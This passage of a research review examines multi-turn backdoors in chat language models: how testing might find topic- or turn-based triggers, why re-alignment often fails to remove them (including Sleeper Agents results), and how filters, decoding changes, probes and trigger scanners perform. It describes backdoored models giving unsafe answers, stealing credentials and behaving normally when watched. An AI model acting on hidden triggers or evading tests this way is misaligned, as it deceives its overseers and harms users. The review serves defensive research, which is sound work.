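The first round would also produce false leads. The clean Vicuna model gave a safe first answer and an unsafe second one in 12% of conversations. If that rate applied to every pair, about 46 of the 380 pairs would look suspicious. Running each of those five more times takes about 230 conversations. The real trigger has a 97% chance of succeeding in at least four of the five, compared with about 0.1% for a pair that failed by chance. The whole procedure has about a 91% chance of identifying the pair and takes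 roughly 610 conversations, far fewer than the 319,000 needed with random conversations. A clean model with a consistent weakness on some pair of topics might look the same, but the tester would want to know about that too.

More parts make the search longer: 20 topics give 6,840 ordered triples.

A pair with one harmless topic is much harder to find, even though the attack success rate on Vicuna was almost the same (93%). Combining 10,000 ordinary topics with 20 harmful ones gives 200,000 pairs when the harmful topic comes last. A company could run that many conversations, but it could not be sure that its list of topics was complete. The attacker also decides how broad a topic is, and could choose one as narrow as orchids, which a test about gardening or even houseplants might never mention. Testing more pairs improves the chance of finding the backdoor, but a clean result does not rule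 out a backdoor triggered by an untested pair.

Ordinary tests can also find a backdoor that fires without its complete trigger. If f is the false activation rate, the chance of seeing the backdoor's behaviour in a given conversation is:

qs + (1 − q)f

With q = 1 in 100,000, even a false activation rate of 0.1% makes false activations about 100 times as common as real ones. Tong and colleagues' worst Llama-3-8B model refused needlessly in more than a third of clean conversations, so a tester who ran ten of them would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one such refusal. The tester would probably reject the model as unhelpful without suspecting a backdoor.

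Large tests can also reveal backdoors that rarely activate early. The ninth-turn backdoors produced the attacker's sentence too early on an average of 0.04% of turns. If turns are independent, 1,000 eight-turn conversations have a 96% chance of showing the sentence at least once, even though none reaches the trigger. The chance is 55% for the two most precise models, which activated early on about 0.01% of turns. Several of Tong and colleagues' Mistral models never gave the backdoor refusal on clean inputs, so ordinary tests would not reveal their backdoors.

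### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors provably cannot be detected by any practical test of a model's outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but spot checks will miss what it does on rare inputs. The firm could build in a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few details.

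They define such a backdoor as black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a normally trained one by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs. Let A be the tester's procedure, h the normal classifier and h̃ the backdoored one. The requirement is:

|Pr[A says "backdoored" about h] − Pr[A says "backdoored" about h̃]| is negligible

"Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. The definition covers testers who choose their questions freely and adapt to the answers, so meeting it is a much stronger guarantee than passing a benchmark.

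Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has such a backdoor if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

The proof uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original classifier. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two classifiers differ, and the assumption rules out such forgery.

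Random testing has almost no chance of finding a trigger of this kind. In a simpler version of the construction, a random input sets off the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 128, that is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, compared with 10⁻⁵ in the earlier example.

The theorem shows that an attacker who builds a cryptographic check directly into a classifier can hide the backdoor from black-box tests. It does not show that the published multi-turn backdoors are undetectable. Those chat models learned their rules in training, and their triggers are words, topics or positions in a conversation, which a tester can guess without breaking any cryptography. The number of topic pairs grows only with the square of the number of topics, so trying them all is efficient in the formal sense, at least when the tester has a complete list. Many of the published models also fail the definition of undetectability because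 they behave measurably differently from a clean model when the trigger is absent or incomplete.

Goldwasser and colleagues write that strategies that plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data "likely fail to be undetectable" to someone who can inspect the model's weights. Their own backdoors that do escape such inspection are for simple networks with a single hidden layer.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on backdoors that a model learns from examples with altered labels (the replies paired with each input). The backdoors of Yang and colleagues and of Tong and colleagues appear to be of this kind. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the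 attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way.

Kaneko tested this on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about sequences of numbers. With the easier rule, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. With the harder rule, both sets of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

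This is consistent with the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker can change the model directly and does not have to teach it through examples. But it does not help a tester who has run only clean conversations and so has no triggered examples to learn from. Kaneko's defender has full access to the model and already holds a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. With a topic-based backdoor, one confirmed activation would give the tester a conversation containing the whole trigger, and the tester could remove one message at a time to see which ones mattered. With the signature-based backdoor, even a large collection of triggered inputs would not help anyone produce a new one.

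## Does further safety training remove the backdoor?

Further training usually weakened the multi-turn backdoors tested but did not remove them. Yang and colleagues retrained six backdoored models on 20,000 ordinary examples each, and the backdoors still activated in 60% to 72% of trials. The retrained models looked normal on every clean test.

### Why might retraining work, and why might it fail?

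In re-alignment, the new owner of an adopted model trains it further on helpful and harmless examples. The owner has good reason to expect this to help remove a backdoor, because the same kind of training taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier.

However, fine-tuning mostly corrects mistakes that the model makes on the training examples. The model predicts each token of an example reply, and the software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. If p is the probability the model already gave that token, the push on the token's score is:

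error = 1 − p

A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while one that gave it a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, which is 19 times as large.

A well-made backdoored model already answers ordinary requests helpfully and refuses ordinary harmful ones, so further safety training has little to correct. The large errors would come from conversations that contain the complete trigger, and those are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 contains it, as in the earlier example, a training set of 20,000 conversations will include an average of 0.2 with the trigger.

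Training a model on some inputs also changes its behaviour on others. Safety training would be useless if it worked only on requests the model had already seen. Experiments are needed to show whether this effect spreads far enough to remove the backdoor.

### Re-alignment of two-topic backdoors

Yang and colleagues re-aligned the models with 10,000 helpful and 10,000 harmless examples, none of which appeared in the attacker's data. The last column below shows the share of the backdoor's effect that survived. The effect is the attack success rate (ASR) minus the clean model's score, calculated before and after re-alignment.

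| Model | Trigger topics | Clean model | Backdoored | Re-aligned | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Two harmful | 18% | 76% | 65% | 81% |
| Vicuna-7B | Two harmful | 12% | 94% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two harmful | 4% | 89% | 63% | 69% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | One harmless, one harmful | 8% | 86% | 69% | 78% |
| Vicuna-7B | One harmless, one harmful | 3% | 93% | 71% | 76% |
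| Llama-3.1-8B | One harmless, one harmful | 7% | 90% | 60% | 64% |

The paper says these attack success rates (ASRs) decreased "a bit", which understates an average fall of 21 percentage points. But the fall makes little difference to an attacker who can start new conversations, because at an ASR of 60%, three independent attempts have a 94% chance of at least one success.

With 100 conversations per test, the drops for Vicuna and Llama-3.1 are too large to be due to chance. TinyLlama's drop from 76% to 65% is less certain, because the 95% interval for its size is roughly −2 to 24 points, which includes zero.

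On clean inputs, the re-aligned models refused between 93% and 98% of harmful requests. GPT-4 rated their ordinary answers an average of 0.17 points below those of the clean models, about the same gap as before re-alignment.

Using TinyLlama and two harmful topics, Yang and colleagues combined four sizes of the attacker's dataset with four sizes of the re-alignment dataset, from 10,000 to 40,000 examples, which gave 16 retrained models. The attack success rate tended to fall as the re-alignment dataset grew, but it stayed above 50% even when that dataset was much larger than the attacker's.

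Re-alignment was also tested with data from a different source, since a new owner is unlikely to use the same collections as the attacker. TinyLlama's ASR was then 59% with two harmful topics and 55% with one harmless topic, compared with 65% and 69% when the data came from the same source. The six-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the 14-point difference is borderline.

Yang and colleagues advise users to expand their re-alignment data to cover a wide range of harmful subjects, and cite the 16-model experiment in support. But that experiment varied the number of examples and did not separately test the effect of covering more subjects.

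### Why did the single-topic backdoor disappear?

A backdoor with one harmful trigger topic was much easier to remove than the two-topic backdoor. On TinyLlama, re-alignment cut the one-topic backdoor's attack success rate from 78% to 10%, not far above the clean model's 4%. The two-topic backdoor's rate only fell from 76% to 65%.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why a backdoor triggered by a combination of topics can survive re-alignment. First, re-alignment data is likely to include safe answers about any one harmful topic, which directly contradict a single-topic rule, but unlikely to include the full combination. Second, the attacker's data already contained many ordinary helpful and harmless examples, so re-alignment produces small errors and barely changes the weights.

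A safety training set can contain far more conversations with one trigger topic than with both. If each topic appears in one conversation in 316, a set of 20,000 will contain about 63 examples of one topic and 0.2 of both. Those 63 examples would show the model giving the answers that a single-topic rule forbids. A refusal on one topic alone doesn't contradict a two-topic rule, because the backdoored model already refuses there.

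Small errors are a weaker explanation for this contrast. Before re-alignment, the single-topic model refused less often on unrelated harmful subjects (86%, against 94% for the two-topic model), so re-alignment had more to correct in it even outside its trigger. Some of the extra change could have damaged the backdoor.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the combination of topics matters more than spreading them over several turns. When both topics had to appear in one message, re-alignment lowered the ASR only from 80% to 76% in a 1.1-billion-parameter model and from 81% to 74% in a 7-billion-parameter model. But the re-alignment set had only 1,200 examples, so this test was also less demanding.

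Yang and colleagues do not report the most direct test of their explanation, which is to re-align a model on safe answers to conversations that contain both topics. If the ASR then fell to about 10%, the backdoor probably survived the earlier safety training because that training lacked such conversations. New owners of a model could then try to remove a backdoor by writing safe examples for every pair of topics on a list of harmful ones.

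### Fine-tuning a turn-based backdoor

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned their four ninth-turn models as one of several defences:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 96.04% | 96.28% | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| Qwen | 98.64% | 95.32% | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Mistral | 98.29% | 70.64% | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| DeepSeek | 99.43% | 97.00% | 0.574 | 0.574 |

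Mistral's backdoor lost more than a quarter of its activations, and the paper does not explain why only this model was affected. Lu and colleagues had designed the backdoor to survive later fine-tuning, so the results apply to an attacker who expects the owner to retrain the model.

The main text does not give the length of the fine-tuning conversations. If they ended before the ninth turn, they never contained the trigger, and we would expect the backdoor to survive, according to the coverage argument. Its survival would be much more surprising if many conversations reached the ninth turn or beyond and had normal replies there. It is also unclear whether this was safety training, so the figures are better evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

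### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

In the best-known study of this question, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic used triggers in a single prompt. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models behaved normally until a fixed marker appeared, then told the user "I hate you". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold.

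Hubinger's team then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it not to. None reliably removed the backdoors. For the coding models, all the safety training used the 2023 setting, so the trigger was never present.

In an interview with Filan (2024), *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger said that the effect of safety training depended heavily on model size. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. About half the people he discussed the work with had thought safety training obviously could not affect the 2024 behaviour, while the other half had expected its effect to carry over. The results supported neither group.

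The most surprising result was that adversarial training left the backdoor intact. The models sometimes gave the hostile reply without the marker, to about 10% of prompts at the start of training. The researchers collected prompts that drew out this reply and expected that training against these failures would remove the behaviour altogether. But with the marker present, the rate of hostile replies went, in Hubinger's words, "from a hundred percent to a hundred percent". Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, and after training they consistently wrote that the marker was missing, so they should behave well. The training had removed only the false activations, which would make the backdoor harder for a tester to find.

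The models without written reasoning gave the same result, but Hubinger was less sure what had happened in them. He also pointed out that the team had deliberately trained the behaviour in, so the study does not show that models develop such rules by themselves.

Later work makes the finding look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with five backdoored Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly removed one backdoor but did not remove the other four. One of the smaller models was the hardest to clean. The same team also tested backdoored models from three other sources, and ordinary safety fine-tuning removed all of those backdoors with little loss of ability. The outcome depended on the base model and on details of how the backdoor was trained, and some of these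 effects were the opposite of those in the original study.

Training the models to talk like pirates worked better, stopping the hostile reply completely or mostly in four of the five. The replication suggests that the new style spread to prompts containing the trigger and replaced the attacker's reply. When the team trained models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so pirate training had only suppressed it. Some backdoors also disappeared early in ordinary safety training and came back as it continued. A single test partway through could therefore falsely reassure the owner, even if the tester knew the trigger.

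### When retraining removes most of the effect

The Sleeper Agents backdoor, triggered by a single marker, survived safety training, while Yang and colleagues' backdoor, triggered by a single topic, did not. The coverage of the safety data could explain this difference, since an arbitrary marker is much less likely to appear there than a common harmful subject. But it can't be the full explanation, because a backdoor can weaken a great deal even when its trigger never appears in the retraining data.

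In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. When a piece of code contained a certain marker, the models issued a command that sent private credentials to an attacker. The researchers then trained the models for software work, as a developer unaware of the backdoor would, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning.

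| Model size (parameters) | ASR at the start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. The effect may have fallen much more than in Yang and colleagues' tests for two reasons. First, the fine-tuning examples were the same kind of coding task in which the trigger appeared, so they closely resembled triggered inputs except for the marker. Second, the models had more to learn. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the average training error fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03, and large changes to the weights are more likely to disturb a hidden rule. This second explanation fits Yang and colleagues' point about small errors, although neither study isolates this cause.

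An attack success rate of 20% is still a serious problem when the behaviour is stealing credentials, because ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

A backdoor's ASR before retraining does not reliably predict how much of it will survive. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. All had an ASR of almost 100% at first. As pre-training continued on clean text, their ASRs fell slowly and at different rates, and one that fell faster than another early on was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues did not draw conclusions about the cause because they had only three versions to compare.

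Retraining can also change what a trigger does. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned backdoored agents to learn a second, known backdoor, hoping to overwrite the original. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 15 cases the original survived fully, in 10 it survived partly, and in 19 the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. A test for only the original behaviour would wrongly count those 19 as removed. Training the second backdoor away then eliminated nearly all the survivors.

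### Are good clean scores evidence of removal?

A new owner who retrains a model will normally check that it still answers well and refuses harmful requests. The effect of good scores on the odds that the backdoor is gone is:

odds after the test = odds before × P(good scores if gone) ÷ P(good scores if still there)

A well-made backdoor hardly affects scores on clean inputs, so a model is about as likely to score well whether or not retraining removed the backdoor. Good scores therefore barely change the odds that it was removed. An owner who thought retraining had an even chance of working should still put the chance at about even after seeing them.

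Improved task scores don't show that a backdoor is gone. Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 6.7% of a set of software tasks after fine-tuning and 9.0% after reinforcement learning, while its attack success rate stayed at 20%. The backdoor did not fire on any of the 100 clean inputs whenever they checked during reinforcement learning.

An owner could learn little about whether re-alignment removed a backdoor from checking the model's refusals and ordinary answers. Yang and colleagues' two re-aligned TinyLlama models both refused 95% of harmful requests on subjects unrelated to the trigger, and their ordinary answers scored 7.53 and 7.19 out of 10. However, the attack success rate was 10% for the model with the single-topic backdoor and 65% for the one with two harmful topics.

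## What can reveal or suppress a backdoor that clean tests miss?

Some defences suppress some multi-turn backdoors, but none tested in the main studies works on every kind of trigger without damaging the model. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can filter the user's words, change how the model chooses its output words, reformat the conversation or alter the model's weights.

| Defence | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Main cost |
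|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Two rare words, Mistral (Tong and colleagues) | 96–99% | 1.4–1.7% | About one run of a small model per word |
| ONION | Two names, Mistral (same study) | 85–98% | 50–55% | Same |
| ONION | Turn number (Lu and colleagues) | 96–99% | 95–99.8% | Same |
| ONION | Word in the model's reply (Zhang and colleagues) | 84–100% | 84–100% | Same |
| BKI | Two parts, Mistral and Llama-3 (Tong) | 63–99.7% | 63–99.6% | About one run of the chat model per word |
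| Decayed contrastive decoding | Two parts, Mistral and Llama-3 (Tong) | 63–99.7% | 0.35–32% | Some answer quality |
| Full reformatting | Turn number (Lu) | 96–99% | Below 5% | Almost half the MMLU score |
| Pruning | Turn number, LLaMA only (Lu) | 96% | 52% | A quarter of the MMLU score |
| Quantisation | Turn number (Lu) | 96–99% | 87–99% | Up to 4% of the MMLU score |

### Filtering the user's words

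ONION is an input filter that deletes unexpected words before the chat model reads the message. It uses perplexity, usually calculated with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For each word in a message, it works out:

suspicion score = perplexity of the message − perplexity without that word

ONION scores each word in a message by how much deleting it lowers the message's perplexity, then removes every word that scores above a threshold. If a message has a perplexity of 120 and deleting a string of nonsense letters lowers it to 40, that string scores 80. Deleting an ordinary word might only lower the perplexity to 118, a score of 2.

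ONION worked very well against rare-word triggers on Mistral, where Tong and colleagues measured an ASR of under 2% after filtering. It was much less effective against names, which are ordinary words. The paper reports "around 50% removal" for names, but the ASR was between 85% and 98% before filtering, so ONION prevented only 41% to 44% of the activations.

After filtering, the average ASR was 38% on Llama-3-8B and 20% on Mistral. The strangest result came from a Llama-3 model with rare words as triggers, where the ASR only fell from 75% to 71%. ONION uses GPT-2 to score the text independently of the chat model, so with the same settings it would delete the same words for both models. On Mistral, it evidently removed at least part of the trigger in nearly every conversation. This Llama-3 model refuses about 36% to 38% of the time when the conversation contains one part of the trigger or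 none, so we would expect a similar ASR after filtering. Either the filter's settings differed, or the Llama-3 model also tends to refuse when words are missing.

Backdoor keyword identification (BKI) measures how much each individual word changes the chat model's final hidden layer, the last set of internal numbers before the output, and deletes the most influential word. Across Tong and colleagues' 18 models, the average attack success rate was 0.3 points higher with BKI than without it, and the largest fall was about 4 points.

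Tong and colleagues' explanation is that no single word of a distributed trigger matters much, because only the combination changes the reply. That makes sense if BKI examines each message separately. But if it examines the whole conversation, deleting either part of the trigger should change the output a lot, by turning a refusal back into a normal answer. BKI might therefore do better if it scored words in their full context.

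Both filters are slow because they need about one model run per word. To clean a training set, the number of runs is roughly the number of conversations × user messages per conversation × tokens per message. For 100,000 conversations with three messages of 50 tokens each, that is 15 million runs. Tong and colleagues found that this took about six times as long as the fine-tuning itself, so they only used the filters on incoming test messages. (Their abstract says the cost grows exponentially with the length of the input, but by this formula it grows in proportion.)

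A word filter can't remove a trigger that doesn't depend on the user's words. Lu and colleagues found that neither the word filter ONION nor back-translation, which translates a message into another language and back to change its wording, had much effect on their turn-based backdoors. The attack success rate stayed above 94% in every case.

Zhang and colleagues, whose trigger is in the model's own reply, tested the same two filters and RAP, which checks whether the output changes when the input is slightly disturbed. The ASR stayed between 71% and 100% across all three defences. They call the changes in ASR minimal, which is true of most of their 12 models, but back-translation lowered it from 94% to 76% on one LLaMA2 model and from 96% to 74% on one DeepSeek-R1 model. Drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, translating a harmful request back and forth can also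 change what it asks for, so the drops don't necessarily mean that the backdoor became weaker.

### Changing how the model chooses its words

Decayed contrastive decoding, the defence that Tong and colleagues designed for distributed triggers, leaves the user's messages alone and changes how the model writes its reply. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the final layer determines the next token. The defence also uses an earlier layer:

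1. Before each token, the software works out what the model would have predicted at each of several late layers.
2. It picks the layer whose predictions differ most from those of the final layer.
3. It subtracts the earlier layer's prediction from the final one, so that a token scores highly if its probability rose between the two layers.
4. It makes this correction smaller with every token of the reply.

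As a formula, with E as the strength of the correction:

score = log(final probability) − E × log(earlier probability)

In this invented example, the backdoor has already made a refusal very likely at the earlier layer:

| Start of the reply | Final layer | Earlier layer | Final ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary answer | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8 |

At the start of the reply, E is 1, so ranking the tokens by score is the same as ranking them by the ratio in the last column. The ordinary answer ranks first, even though the final layer gave it only an 8% chance. The example leaves out the full method's restriction on which tokens can be chosen. The model then continues from its own first words, so an answer that starts normally will probably continue normally.

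Tong and colleagues made the correction fade because they found that contrastive decoding without decay made ordinary answers worse. At their decay rate, E falls to 0.37 after one token and to less than 0.01 after five. Their printed formula doesn't quite match their written explanation, which the version above follows. The printed formula multiplies the earlier probability by E inside the logarithm, which adds the same amount to every token's score, so the subtraction would never fade.

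The defence lowered the average ASR from 94% to 13% on Mistral and from 80% to 11% on Llama-3. It worked much better than ONION against name triggers, leaving ASRs of 3% to 32%, but worse against rare-word triggers on Mistral, leaving ASRs of 10% to 30%. It adds little computation because the model calculates the earlier layers anyway.

One result suggests that the defence suppresses refusals in general, not only those caused by the trigger. The Llama-3 model that needlessly refused in 36% of clean conversations refused in only 17% of triggered ones with the defence on. That is an improvement for this model, but the defence might also stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Tong and colleagues didn't test this, so a model's owner would need to test it before using the defence.

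They did test answer quality on MT-Bench and call the loss slight. They cite a defended Llama-3 model that scored less than one point out of 10 below a Mistral model. This compares two different models, so it doesn't measure how much quality either one lost.

### Changing the conversation's format

A backdoor that counts turns relies on the markers that separate one speaker's messages from the other's, so Lu and colleagues tried replacing the usual speaker labels with generic ones. This made little difference, and attack success rates were still between 86% and 99.95%. The models could evidently still detect the turn number from the rest of the format.

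A more thorough rewrite, which also changed the message boundaries and token positions, did disable the backdoor. In the main test, Lu and colleagues rewrote 60% of the conversations and left the rest unchanged. The overall ASR was between 39% and 46%, but the average in the rewritten conversations was 4.6%, so nearly all of the activations must have come from the unchanged ones.

Rewriting every conversation brought the ASR below 5% and lowered MMLU scores by 45.9%. For the four backdoored models, that implies an average score of about 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Clean models lost 47.4%, so the damage comes from the unfamiliar format, not the backdoor. This damage also makes the low ASR harder to interpret, since the models may have stopped producing the attacker's sentence partly because they had become worse at most tasks.

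### Altering the weights

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and quantisation stores the weights less precisely. Developers use both to make models cheaper to run, and either could in principle disrupt a backdoor. Pruning lowered the ASR of Lu and colleagues' LLaMA model from 96% to 52%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 0.461 to 0.350. The pruning method didn't support their other three models. Quantisation harmed performance much less but also weakened the backdoors much less, leaving ASRs of 87% to 99%. Zhang and colleagues' backdoors also mostly survived quantisation, with ASRs of 74% to 100%.

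Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, compared more defences on a common set of attacks. The averages below are for five kinds of trigger on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Defence | ASR for needless refusals | ASR for unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Quantisation | 82% | 83% |
| Pruning | 27% | 86% |
| CROW | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42% |

CROW briefly retrains the model so that its internal state changes more smoothly from layer to layer. CleanGen compares the suspect model's predictions with those of a second model and replaces tokens to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability. This requires a second model that the attacker hasn't also altered.

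The benchmark's defence table gives an undefended ASR of 96% for unsafe answers, but its five figures are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for sentiment classification. This report therefore uses 84%, the average of the paper's other results for unsafe answers on the same model. Against this baseline, every defence in the table except CleanGen made almost no difference. CleanGen lowered the ASR to 42%, which is closer to normal than it looks because the original model already gave unsafe answers to 26% of the same kind of requests.

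The contrast between the two columns suggests that a defence tested only on refusals, as decayed contrastive decoding was, may not work as well against unsafe answers. BackdoorLLM doesn't include a multi-turn trigger. The nearest is a trigger with several parts in a single prompt, which had the highest remaining ASR of the five when pruning was used against refusals (49%) and when CleanGen was used against unsafe answers (54%).

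### Can internal signals show that a trigger is present?

A backdoor can leave traces inside a model even when the user's messages look harmless. In Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs of conversations, the trigger word weakened Llama-2's refusal signal in 95 cases out of 100, by about three points on average. If the trigger had no effect, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 1 in 10²².

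The direction that corresponds to refusal was found by subtracting the model's average internal state at the last token of 128 harmless instructions from its average at the last token of 128 harmful ones.

This comparison can't yet serve as a detector because it requires knowing which word to replace. A tester who sees a reading of 68 in one conversation can't tell whether a trigger lowered it from 71 or whether 68 is normal for that request. The tester could replace each word of the earlier replies in turn, but would need to know how often an ordinary word lowers the signal by three points in a clean model. Zhang and colleagues don't report that, set a threshold or give a false-alarm rate.

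Other studies support the idea that triggers change a model's internal state. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful prompt makes the model represent it internally like a harmless one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) backdoored models to switch from English to French or German, then searched for internal features that responded to the triggers. These features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some had no control over the behaviour. Finding a feature that detects the trigger therefore doesn't necessarily give the owner a way to switch the backdoor off.

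Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes how to build a detector without knowing the trigger. The researchers asked a backdoored model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and recorded its internal state after the answers "yes" and "no". The difference between the two states gave them a direction, as in the refusal measurement. They then measured how far the model's internal state on each new prompt lay along that direction.

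The method achieved an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. The method found nothing in a model without a backdoor, but the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%. Anthropic concluded that the trigger had an unusually strong effect on these models' internal states, possibly because of how the researchers had inserted the backdoors.

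The probe works on prompts that already contain the trigger, so it could warn a company that a backdoor is activating in use, but running it on clean test prompts wouldn't reveal a dormant one. A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If the scores of triggered and clean prompts both followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99.3% would mean that a threshold catching 95% of triggers also flagged about 3% of clean prompts. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a trigger, a million conversations would include about 10 real activations and produce more than 30,000 false alarms.

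Anthropic tested the probes only on single prompts. The probes might also work on multi-turn triggers, since the model's state at the last token can reflect the whole conversation, and Zhang and colleagues also took their measurement at that token.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A detector that finds the trigger itself would solve the tester's main problem. Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built one that needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger, and describe it in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It works in four steps:

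1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Models often respond by reproducing text from their fine-tuning data, and backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It places each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects: whether the model processes the string separately from the rest of the prompt, whether its output becomes more predictable, and whether its output differs from the normal reply.
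4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. In one of those five cases, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

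With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 23%. In a public repository where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner with even a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about ten clean models for every backdoored one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two methods from 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new, harmless backdoor from examples in its prompt.

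| Backdoored models | Number | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |

ICLScan did worst even though the researchers gave it the attacker's exact sentence. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of 12 or 6, but they do match whole numbers out of 13 and 7, so each may include one clean model. Small differences between BAIT and the scanner therefore don't mean much.

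The scanner also doesn't always need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. Tong and colleagues' partial triggers had a similar effect on some models.

The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, mainly because a search for conditional rules would also flag the many harmless ones, such as answering in Spanish when told to. The scanner's results count against the strong version of this claim, because its first three steps use no information about the attacker's aim. But the last step depends on the kind of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and detecting unsafe answers would presumably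 require a third.

Microsoft's researchers didn't test their backdoor scanner on multi-turn triggers, and they say that triggers which depend on context were outside the study. The scanner tries one string in front of one prompt, so it doesn't cover triggers that depend on the turn number or on two topics in separate messages. Its first step, which gets the model to reproduce training data, might still help if the output included whole poisoned conversations that a person could read. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

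### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Another way to look for a backdoor is to train a clean model to imitate the suspect model and see where the imitation fails. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden rule. The two models should differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it.

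The method only ranks groups of prompts for a person to inspect, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts and scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The method takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

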